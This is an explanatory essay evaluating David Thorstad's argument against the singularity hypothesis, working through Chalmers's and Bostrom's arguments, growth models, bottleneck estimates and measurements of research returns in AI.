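# Is the Singularity Hypothesis Credible? David Thorstad's Critique and the Replies to It

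## What does the singularity hypothesis claim, and what arguments were given for it?

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving artificial intelligence (AI) will grow at an accelerating rate until AI far surpasses people and human history changes fundamentally. The proposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building the next. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized the word "singularity", and the philosophers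 David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom developed Good's brief argument at length.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks those arguments fail. Earlier sceptics mostly doubted that "general intelligence" is a coherent notion, or that machines would get near the human level any time soon. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that the notion is coherent and that machines could soon get near the human level. He disputes the assumptions about growth, so a reader can expect human-level AI and still agree with him.

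Thorstad softened his criticism of the singularity hypothesis between the 2022 and 2024 versions of his paper. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) first appeared in November 2022 as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. In its abstract, Thorstad wrote that the hypothesis rests on "implausible growth assumptions", and the abstract on the institute's web page has "scientifically implausible". The revised version, which *Philosophical Studies* published online in May 2024, calls the assumptions "undersupported" instead. This is a weaker criticism, because an implausible assumption is probably false, while an undersupported one might be true and new evidence could support it. In the body of the paper, Thorstad also changed his recommendation from "very low credence" in the hypothesis to "low credence". He did not fully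 adopt the weaker criticism, though. The 2024 text keeps his remark that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", with a new parenthesis admitting that others may disagree.

### The definition, and how fast is fast

Following Amnon Eden and colleagues, Thorstad defines a singularity hypothesis by three parts: a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a discontinuity in human history caused by that growth. His quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents. He sets aside claims about explosive economic growth as weaker and worth separate study. The discontinuity is a world whose fate lies with machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two defenders he quotes, require at least a hundred to a thousand times the human level. Chalmers requires a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human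 as that human is beyond a mouse. This definition is demanding, and some defenders now prefer a looser one. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) refer only to a period of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research.

How strong the growth claim is depends on what "accelerating" means. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, because each doubling adds more than the one before, but its percentage rate is constant, so every doubling takes equally long. By Thorstad's figures, intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take 20 years, since a thousandfold rise is about ten doublings. That would be astonishingly fast, but slower than the explosion most writers have had in mind.

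They have usually assumed hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, so that the quantity approaches infinity at a finite date. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, illustrates this with an argument from the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are AI systems running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, within which speed doubles infinitely many times.

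Nobody thinks a physical process could do that. Chalmers acknowledges this, and claims only that speed and intelligence might go far beyond the human level before they reach physical limits. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), also calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, citing Thorstad. The report says that in finite systems, friction typically slows growth long before the singular point, producing an S-shaped curve.

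Much depends on whether fast growth would last, and Thorstad uses world population as a cautionary example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and exponential or even hyperbolic curves describe much of that century's growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended such a hyperbolic curve and got an infinite population in 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is a little over eight billion. The United Nations projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Similarly, a steep trend in AI today, even a hyperbolic one, is weak evidence about the trend after intelligence has multiplied a thousandfold.

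The example gives good reason to expect the curve to bend, but it doesn't show where, and the hypothesis requires only that AI progress stay steep until machines are far beyond people. Genewein and colleagues write that the point at which friction takes hold in automated AI research is unknown. Chalmers thinks human thought is probably nowhere near the physical limits, which would leave plenty of room for growth, but that alone is not a reason to expect it. Thorstad puts the burden of proof on defenders to show that a long explosion is likely, and not merely possible, when growth of this kind is rare and seldom lasts.

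### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence: "AI", which is at or above the human level; "AI+", which is more intelligent than any human; and "AI++", or superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will come, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless "defeaters" such as disasters or a decision to stop prevent it. He gives only loose timescales, with AI arriving within centuries and each later step taking decades at most.

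The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on the growth assumption. The first system more intelligent than its creator improves on that creator by some amount δ. If every system can create a successor that is better than itself by at least δ, then by mathematical induction there is a chain of ever better systems that eventually reaches superintelligence. The improvements are kept from shrinking by the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

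The total improvement depends heavily on this thesis. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, even over infinitely many generations. Chalmers himself uses these halving gains to illustrate how the thesis might fail. The thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations would take about a century at two years each, or about four years at one month each. To argue that growth would be fast, Chalmers adds a separate premise that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than brains.

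Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis itself. He suggests that a 10% gain in the relevant capacities would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a gain of well over 10% in the next generation. He also gives the example of the computing pioneer Alan Turing. In Chalmers's view, the difference in design capacity between Turing and an average human was relatively small, but it enabled Turing to design a computer, while an average human would have designed nothing important.

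Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it is no guide to what happens after dozens of rounds of improvement. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but far less able to design intelligent systems, so the example does not show that more intelligence brings more design ability.

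Chalmers's paper partly answers the charge of generalising from one early moment. He needs the thesis to hold only for a single class of systems and a limited number of generations, such as 100. This claim is far more modest than the one Thorstad attacks when he says that a local observation cannot show that growth rates "will continue indefinitely". But it still needs evidence, and the example of Turing is no better evidence about generation 40 than about generation 4,000.

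The confusion between intelligence and design ability is easier to repair, because Chalmers devotes a section of his paper to restating the argument without intelligence. There he requires only some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a looser correlation between that capacity and the abilities people care about. Thorstad replies that the Turing example then fails in another way, since it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small. This seems right about the example, but it is now a weaker criticism of the thesis, because AI systems do have some design ability. Genewein and colleagues list faster matrix-multiplication algorithms and improved circuits for production chips among these systems' results. Researchers can try to measure whether that ability grows in proportion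 from one generation to the next, which the Turing example can't settle.

Chalmers also concedes that for any scale of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore limits the argument to scales that fit the intuitive idea of intelligence, which leaves a lot to intuition.

Chalmers never claimed to have proved the thesis. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he answered 26 commentaries on his earlier paper, called proportionality the key issue and said he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it. He had no knockdown argument and relied partly on speed and numbers. Even if algorithms were already near their limits, he argued, a being that did the work of the Manhattan Project in one second would be many levels beyond us. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in one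 of his audiences, in which a superteacher could teach even better teachers, so there would be a "teaching explosion". Teaching doesn't work like that, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Good's argument has the same form, so believing it requires evidence from AI research that designing AI differs from teaching.

### Bostrom's equation

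Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, at least offers such reasons in detail. He organises them with an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort put into improving the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, models optimization power as the sum of the AI's own contribution, which grows with its intelligence, and a fixed contribution from outside. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel, and growth is roughly linear. Neither case produces a singularity, which would require recalcitrance to fall.

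Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance, the effort needed to add a unit of capability, falls as AI becomes more capable. He assumes that before AI contributes much to its own design, constant human effort doubles its capability every 18 months. Each doubling takes the same effort as the one before but adds twice as many units of capability, so recalcitrance is inversely proportional to capability.

His figures follow in a few lines. Let x be the AI's capability relative to the human effort applied, so that at x = 1 the AI contributes as much to its own improvement as people do. Total effort is then 1 + x and recalcitrance is 1/(kx), which gives

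dx/dt = kx(1 + x), with k = ln 2/18 per month.

When x is tiny this is just the old 18-month doubling. Starting the clock at x = 1, the solution is

x/(1 + x) = ½ · 2^(t/18).

Capability doubles when the left side reaches 2/3, which happens after 7.5 months. It has risen a thousandfold when the left side reaches 1000/1001, after about 17.9 months. At 18 months the right side equals 1, so no finite x satisfies the equation and capability diverges. Thorstad reports the same three figures from Bostrom's book.

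In the right-hand column below, recalcitrance stays constant and everything else, including the starting speed, is unchanged. The comparison shows which assumption produces the dramatic result.

| Capability, relative to the start | Months if recalcitrance falls as 1/x (Bostrom) | Months if recalcitrance is constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 times | 15.5 | 44 |
| 100 times | 17.7 | 102 |
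| 1,000 times | 17.97 | 161 |
| Infinite | 18 | never |

In both columns the AI works on its own improvement. It takes over 13 years to reach a thousandfold gain if recalcitrance is constant, but only a year and a half if recalcitrance falls. The case for low and falling recalcitrance therefore needs examining, and Thorstad sorts Bostrom's arguments for it into three kinds.

Thorstad finds some of Bostrom's evidence plausible but over-interpreted. Bostrom suggests that engineers might quickly streamline the first computer emulation of a human brain, train an AI on a larger stock of knowledge such as the Library of Congress, or run it on more hardware. Each of these would help, but Thorstad sees no reason to think that any would help enough, for long enough, to produce superintelligence. Bostrom also expects diminishing returns on emulations before long. Thorstad thinks other suggestions just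 restate the hypothesis, such as that a single clever software insight might produce superintelligence all at once, or that AI might become able to apply general reasoning to its own design. Either could happen, but Bostrom gives no evidence that either is likely. The last kind of evidence is historical, and Thorstad thinks Bostrom misreads it.

Others share Thorstad's doubts about the over-interpreted group. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a discussion of the same chapter on the web forum LessWrong, one reader asked why a human-level AI that reads very fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. The same question applies to cheap extra hardware. Such gains also happen only once, so they could produce a jump but not a sustained explosion. Another participant suggested that an AI might be unable to use these resources at all until it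 reached some threshold, and would then get them all at once. He acknowledged that the threshold would itself need explaining. Large language models have so far matched the first reader's expectation, since developers train them on much of the public internet from the outset.

### Did chip research get harder?

The historical evidence is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bostrom describes his 18-month doubling under constant effort as roughly in line with Moore's law plus advances in software. Thorstad replies that effort was not constant, citing an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling chip capacity took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising and that Bostrom's model would therefore not produce even exponential growth.

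Thorstad is right that effort rose. But his figure is the effort per doubling, and Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort per unit gained. Thorstad does not convert one into the other, and the conversion changes the picture:

- From 1971 to 2014 is 43 years, or 21.5 doublings at two years each. Transistor counts therefore rose by a factor of 2^21.5, about 3 million.
- A doubling in 2014 added about 3 million times as many transistors to a chip as a doubling in 1971.
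- It took eighteen times the effort. Effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of about 3 million/18, or roughly 165,000.

The eighteen-fold rise in effort does not by itself refute Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance falls. If intelligence grew in proportion to transistor counts, recalcitrance in his sense fell enormously over the period Thorstad cites, though a little less steeply than Bostrom assumed. It fell roughly in inverse proportion to capability to the power 0.81, instead of the power 1. Using 0.81 in the model above delays the divergence from 18 months to about 23.

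Thorstad's objection can still succeed, but only if intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, as he also claims. Even if intelligence grew only as the square root of the transistor count, it rose about 1,700-fold over those 43 years, and effort per unit of intelligence still fell nearly a hundredfold. Effort per unit rose only if intelligence grew more slowly than about the fifth root of the transistor count. If each doubling of hardware adds a fixed step of intelligence, the effort per step rose by the full factor of eighteen, and Bostrom's model yields no explosion.

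## How strong are Thorstad's five reasons for doubt?

A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so the faults in Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments don't show that the singularity hypothesis is false. Thorstad also gives five general reasons to doubt that machine intelligence could grow so fast for so long.

### Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence

Thorstad calls a claim "extraordinary" if it has a low prior probability, which is the probability it deserves before anyone looks at the specific evidence. Suppose some piece of evidence is ten times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. It would raise a prior of 1% to about 9%, but a prior of 20% to about 71%. Two people could therefore agree on all the evidence about AI and still disagree about the singularity because they started with different priors.

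Some critics think Thorstad gives the singularity hypothesis too low an initial probability. A commenter on *Summary*, a digest of his paper posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited a 2020 analysis by David Roodman which suggests that long-run economic growth has been hyperbolic. The commenter saw nothing extraordinary in the idea that this pattern will roughly continue. The economist Michael Kremer reached a similar result in 1993, which the philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026). Kremer found that population growth had sped up over the last million years, roughly in proportion to population itself.

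In another discussion on the forum, Thorstad answered that his paper is about a technological singularity, not an economic one. He also denied that accelerating growth has been the historical norm. In his view, the fastest sustained growth so far has been exponential, and economies have merely moved from slower to faster modes of growth. Commenters replied that the two singularities are closely connected, because technological innovation is the main cause of long-run economic growth. They added that moving from slower to faster growth over time is what they mean by acceleration.

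The commenters seem right about the history. A growth rate that rises over many centuries has accelerated, whether it rose smoothly or in steps. But population no longer follows that pattern, as the failure of von Foerster's forecast showed. Thorstad's distinction between economic growth and growth in intelligence also matters. Vast numbers of cheap machines doing human-level work might make an economy explode even if none of them were much more intelligent than a person. The commenter who cited Roodman accepted that explosive economic growth would not imply a singularity in intelligence, but thought a very large rise in intelligence would be unsurprising in such a world. That is plausible, though it rests on a forecast that Thorstad says most economists regard as fringe. The historical record therefore justifies a higher prior for a period of accelerating progress, but it gives much less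 support to the claim that intelligence will keep accelerating through a thousandfold rise.

### Good ideas become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The fish near the surface go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s they approved fewer than one, which means the rate halved roughly every nine years. In agriculture, rich countries raised their real research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15%.

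The drug figures probably overstate the problem, since stricter safety rules and larger trials also raise the cost of getting a drug approved. But regulation alone can't easily explain similar declines in drugs, crops and computer chips.

One objection is that AI researchers might not get stuck as human researchers did. Thorstad partly agrees, since some of the decline comes from the growing stock of knowledge that each new researcher has to master, and machines are good at that. But he thinks the main difficulty is the problem itself, whoever works on it, because any sensible researcher makes the easy discoveries first. This seems right, and many defenders of explosive growth accept it. Thorstad points out that Roodman's own model builds in declining research productivity, the rate of proportional progress obtained from a fixed amount of research effort.

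He adds that even a slow decline compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. The eighteenfold rise in chip research effort works out to about 14% per doubling. At that rate, after a thousandfold gain, the next doubling would take nearly four times as much effort as the first. Whether an increase of that size prevents acceleration depends on how fast AI adds to research effort.

### Bottlenecks

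Some steps in a process may resist every attempt to speed them up. Following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, Thorstad imagines an algorithm in which engineers can speed up nine-tenths of the work but not the remaining tenth. If they make the nine-tenths run s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s).

If the part of a process that takes nine-tenths of the running time is made 10 times faster, the whole process runs about 5.3 times faster. If that part is made 100 times faster, the whole runs about 9.2 times faster. Even if that part took no time, the whole would run only ten times faster.

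This limits the speed of growth but does not halt it. Thorstad is inconsistent here. He first writes that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but he writes in his summary that a single one "would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion". His example supports the second statement only if an explosion means that doubling times keep shrinking without limit. If AI research were capped at ten times its current speed, it would still fit a decade of progress into each year.

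The ceiling could also rise. If better AI took over most of the remaining tenth of the work, leaving only a hundredth of the total, the limit would be a hundredfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this possibility in a growth model. As technology improves, each unit of computing power supplies more AI research, and the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks. The model shows how a bottleneck might shrink, but it isn't evidence that one will, because it assumes that this share falls by a fixed percentage for every 1% of technological progress.

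Human labour is only one possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists data, and computing power for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers. Any of these could hold back progress if the other inputs can't replace it. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. At 0 they work only in fixed proportions, so more of one is useless without more of the other.

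A standard formula combines research computing power K and research labour L into total research effort F, with a weight γ on computing power:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Thorstad's example is the special case with σ = ½ and γ = 0.1, where K stands for the part that cannot speed up. If cheap AI researchers multiplied research labour by a thousand while K stayed fixed, research effort would rise about 9.9-fold with σ = ½, but about 816-fold with σ = 2. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on σ, which researchers can try to estimate.

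Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour in AI research. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From the size of this shift, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make computing power and labour strong substitutes.

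They then tried a different model, in which the relevant input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of the largest current AI models. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is near zero, extra researchers add almost nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

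The two estimates conflict because the largest models kept growing. A unit of computing power got cheaper, but the price of an experiment near the frontier rose even faster than wages. The estimate that treats raw computing power as the input therefore shows companies switching to something cheaper, while the one that treats large experiments as the input shows them paying ever more for something they could not do without.

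Neither estimate is reliable enough to decide the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they took the one-to-three ratio of OpenAI's spending on research and training computing in 2024, as given in a press report, and applied it to every company in every year. In effect this assumes that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". As for the first estimate, if raw computing power were the right input, adding the scale of training to the regression should not change the result, but it does. In one of their robustness checks, a different calculation of computing prices also lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which moves it from substitutes to slightly on the complements side. They call this result qualitatively similar, but the difference seems larger than that.

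*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that AI researchers could also get around a shortage of computing power by extrapolating better from small experiments, running experiments more efficiently, or turning to methods that need less computing. But the paper also notes that some improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when models are trained with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains when they are trained with little, so small tests might have led researchers to underrate it.

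Of Thorstad's five reasons, bottlenecks pose the most serious threat to a software intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration from better software on a fixed stock of computing hardware. Whitfill and Wu think that if labour and computing power are complements, such an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances, which they consider fairly implausible. The objection is much weaker if the two inputs are substitutes, and it is also weaker if the supply of computing power keeps growing.

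### Physical constraints

Thorstad expects this supply to run into physical limits, and his main example is the end of Moore's law. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and at smaller sizes quantum effects interfere with their operation. Dense chips also overheat, and new factories cost billions of dollars.

These are mostly limits on how many transistors fit on a chip. AI developers care about total computing power, which they can also increase by buying more chips and using designs better suited to AI. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, amounts to only 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI, the research group that published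 the estimate, finds some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

So computing power for AI has kept growing even though Moore's law has slowed. Thorstad could fairly reply that much of this growth comes from spending, which has limits too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023, and its computing costs are growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, its annual spending would rise from about $40 billion to over $2.5 trillion in three years. Very few companies could ever spend that much, so unless AI brings in similar sums, the growth has to slow within a few years.

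Thorstad does not estimate how much room is left below the physical limits. Ord notes that an explosion could also stall well before reaching the limits of intelligence itself, for instance at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. These nearer limits are a bigger problem for the hypothesis than the physical ones, but nobody knows where they lie either. Better software gets more out of the same chips, so hardware limits alone do not rule out a software intelligence explosion.

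### Intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs

Even if computing power kept growing, intelligence might not keep up. Thorstad argues that intelligence has lagged far behind hardware, so exponential growth in intelligence would need even faster growth in computing power. His main evidence comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso 2022), which compares computing power with performance in five fields. In each field, performance rises by roughly the same amount with every tenfold increase in computing power.

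| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the computing power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points |
| Weather three days ahead | Average temperature error | 0.33°F smaller |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of wells that succeed | 43 percentage points |

Performance on these measures therefore rises in a straight line if computing power grows exponentially. But the evidence is uneven. Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable figures on computing power for only five models. For oil, they meant to study four companies but kept only BP, because the data for the others were too sparse or looked unreliable. As the easy wells ran out, the success rate for a given amount of computing power fell by 14 percentage points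 a year, and the BP figure leaves out this decline.

The choice of measures is a bigger problem. A protein score can't exceed 100, a success rate can't exceed 100%, and a forecast error can't fall below zero. No system could show exponential growth for long on such scales, however capable it became.

Chess ratings have no upper limit, but Ord objects to them because an Elo rating is a logarithm of a player's strength. Strength is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so a gain of 242 points multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about four. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs improved by an average of 37.6 points a year. The same improvement is linear in Elo and exponential in strength, which grows by about 24% a year and doubles roughly every three years.

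Thorstad therefore can't use the chess record to show that intelligence grows only linearly. But ten times the computing power yields only four times the strength, so a weaker form of his point holds even on the scale least favorable to him.

He also challenges defenders to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially, and says that none has yet appeared. There is now at least one candidate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Ord reports that these "time horizons" have grown exponentially in recent years, and perhaps faster, but he does not think they measure general intelligence. A time horizon resembles the average time a machine runs between failures, which can become infinite if the machine stops making mistakes. If a system's reliability rose from 99% to 99.9% to 100%, its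 failures would fall from one per hundred tasks to one per thousand to none. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

The measurement problem is at least as damaging to defenders of the hypothesis. Thorstad notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Without an agreed scale, nobody can say whether they did. But nobody can say whether AI will become a thousand times more intelligent than people either, and those who predict it need to explain what they mean. Chalmers's comparison with the gap between a human and a mouse is meaningful without a scale, but it is too vague to support calculations of growth.

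Some conclusions do not depend on the scale. Ord shows that if a quantity heads for infinity at a finite date, so does its logarithm. But the scale does affect whether growth counts as exponential and what a model like Bostrom's predicts. If intelligence is measured in Elo, each doubling of computing power adds a fixed step of about 73 points, so Bostrom's model yields no explosion. If it is measured in strength, which rises as roughly the 0.6 power of computing power, the model does yield one. The results differ because Bostrom assumes that an AI's contribution to its own design is proportional to its intelligence. Choosing a scale therefore means choosing an assumption about design work, and chess results cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth.

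A more useful measure would track how much AI contributes to AI research. The commenter who cited Roodman suggests the price of AI work equivalent to a year of a researcher's labour, and thinks the strongest arguments for something like a singularity rely on economic quantities like this, not on "intelligence". This price would show whether research effort was becoming abundant fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, although it could not show that machines had become a thousand times more intelligent than people.

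## Can AI progress accelerate while ideas get harder to find?

In the second post of a blog series about his paper, Thorstad drew a stronger conclusion from the growing difficulty of research than the paper does. He wrote that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, "the pace of doubling will steadily slow", even if self-improving AI systems do all the research. The commenter on *Summary* who cited Roodman replied that this does not follow, because the research effort of AI systems can grow faster than the difficulty of the work, and added that the paper avoids this mistake.

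Thorstad seems to accept the logic of this reply. Jaime Sevilla made a similar criticism under a later digest of the paper, also titled *Summary*. He argued that in standard economic models, growth is hyperbolic even with strongly diminishing returns to innovation, if AI can do most economically useful tasks and economic output can be turned into more AI workers. Thorstad answered that "of course" diminishing returns are not a decisive obstacle, since anyone can offset them by strengthening the other growth assumptions. But diminishing returns are only one of his five reasons for doubt, and he places the burden of proof on defenders to give an argument strong enough to overcome all five.

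That is a fair request, but it leaves open what evidence would be enough. Another commenter in the same discussion asked what would convince Thorstad, short of an actual intelligence explosion. Growth models suggest a partial answer, because they reduce this part of the dispute to a number researchers can try to measure.

### The condition for acceleration

The models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

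dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power supplies. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, captures the loss from duplicated work. If λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β, which is positive, captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For example, AI developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of data, and they can't make those gains again.

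Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If L stays constant, this rate falls as A rises, so Thorstad's blog post is right about a fixed research staff. With β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.41 times as long as the one before. In Jones's account, technology has kept growing exponentially only because the population, and with it the number of researchers, has also grown exponentially.

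AI could replace population growth in this role. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, C. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = CA. As Ord shows, substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is positive, so if β is between 0 and λ, progress accelerates even though every doubling requires more research than the last.

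If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2. When efficiency doubles, so does the AI workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of about 1.52. But ideas also become harder to find, which slows research by a factor of about 1.41, so each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and the harder ideas slow research by a factor of about 1.68, so each doubling takes about 1.11 times as long as the last.

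The table shows how long larger gains take, as a multiple of the time for the first doubling. In the last column, a fixed human staff does the research and β is 0.5.

| Gain in efficiency | AI research, r = 1.2 | AI research, r = 1 | AI research, r = 0.8 | Fixed human staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| About 1,000 times (10 doublings) | 7.5 | 10 | 16.7 | 75 |
| About 1 million times (20 doublings) | 11.2 | 20 | 64 | 2,470 |
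| Infinite | 14.9 | never | never | never |

In the long run, r = 1.2 and r = 0.8 lead to completely different outcomes, but the times they take to reach the first thousandfold gain differ by only a little more than a factor of two. So if something stops the process after a thousandfold gain, the threshold at r = 1 matters less than it may seem. The table doesn't show how long the first doubling takes, which depends on δ and C. If AI supplied a lot of research labour from the start, the early doublings could be very quick even with r below 1.

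The same arithmetic changes what we can conclude from the chip figures that Thorstad uses against Bostrom. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times, so chip research had an r of about 5. If chips had done their own research, with research labour growing in proportion to the number of transistors, Moore's law would have accelerated sharply. But people did the research, and the growth in transistors did not increase the number of researchers nearly as much. Whether ideas get harder to find fast enough to stop a self-improving system depends on how much extra research labour each improvement supplies, so the chip figures don't show that they do.

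The model describes AI researchers becoming cheaper and more numerous, not more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and says that nobody working with such a model has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so if that helped more. This is reasonable for the speed of research. But Thorstad disputes the claim that machines will become far more intelligent than people, and a larger supply of researchers wouldn't by itself make them so.

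Ord also warns that the equation assumes a power law. If growth instead followed dA/dt = A log(A), efficiency would grow faster than any exponential but would never become infinite at a finite date. The division of outcomes into slowing, exponential and hyperbolic growth therefore depends partly on the choice of equation.

### Estimates of r

In Jones's model, if research labour grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Researchers can therefore measure r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubled every twelve months and efficiency every ten, r would be 1.2.

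Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made early estimates of this kind in 2024, including for software that does linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used a similar ratio to ask whether software progress could sustain its own acceleration once AI had fully automated AI research. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson then modelled mathematically when strong growth would occur, and argued that the evidence from machine learning makes it plausible.

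Some figures in that paper were wrong when Kirk-Giannini shared it online for feedback. A reader compared them with the 2024 estimates and found that the paper gave an r of 1.51 for linear programming, where the reader saw a median of 1.077 in the source. The paper also gave the lower end of a 90% confidence interval as 0.082 instead of 0.82. Kirk-Giannini acknowledged the misplaced decimal point. He also acknowledged taking a figure of 1.58 from the source's more complex model when he had meant to use its simpler method, which gave 1.66. He did not directly address the 1.077 figure.

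The reader also asked whether the two papers' models were similar enough to use β from one in the other. Kirk-Giannini replied that the extra terms in the 2024 model affect only the complex estimates, and that he preferred the simple ones because they depend less on the choice of model. This answers the question about method, but the estimates still only weakly support an explosion. 1.58 and 1.66 are well above the threshold, but 1.077 is barely above it, and the corrected interval of 0.82 to 2.42 includes values on both sides.

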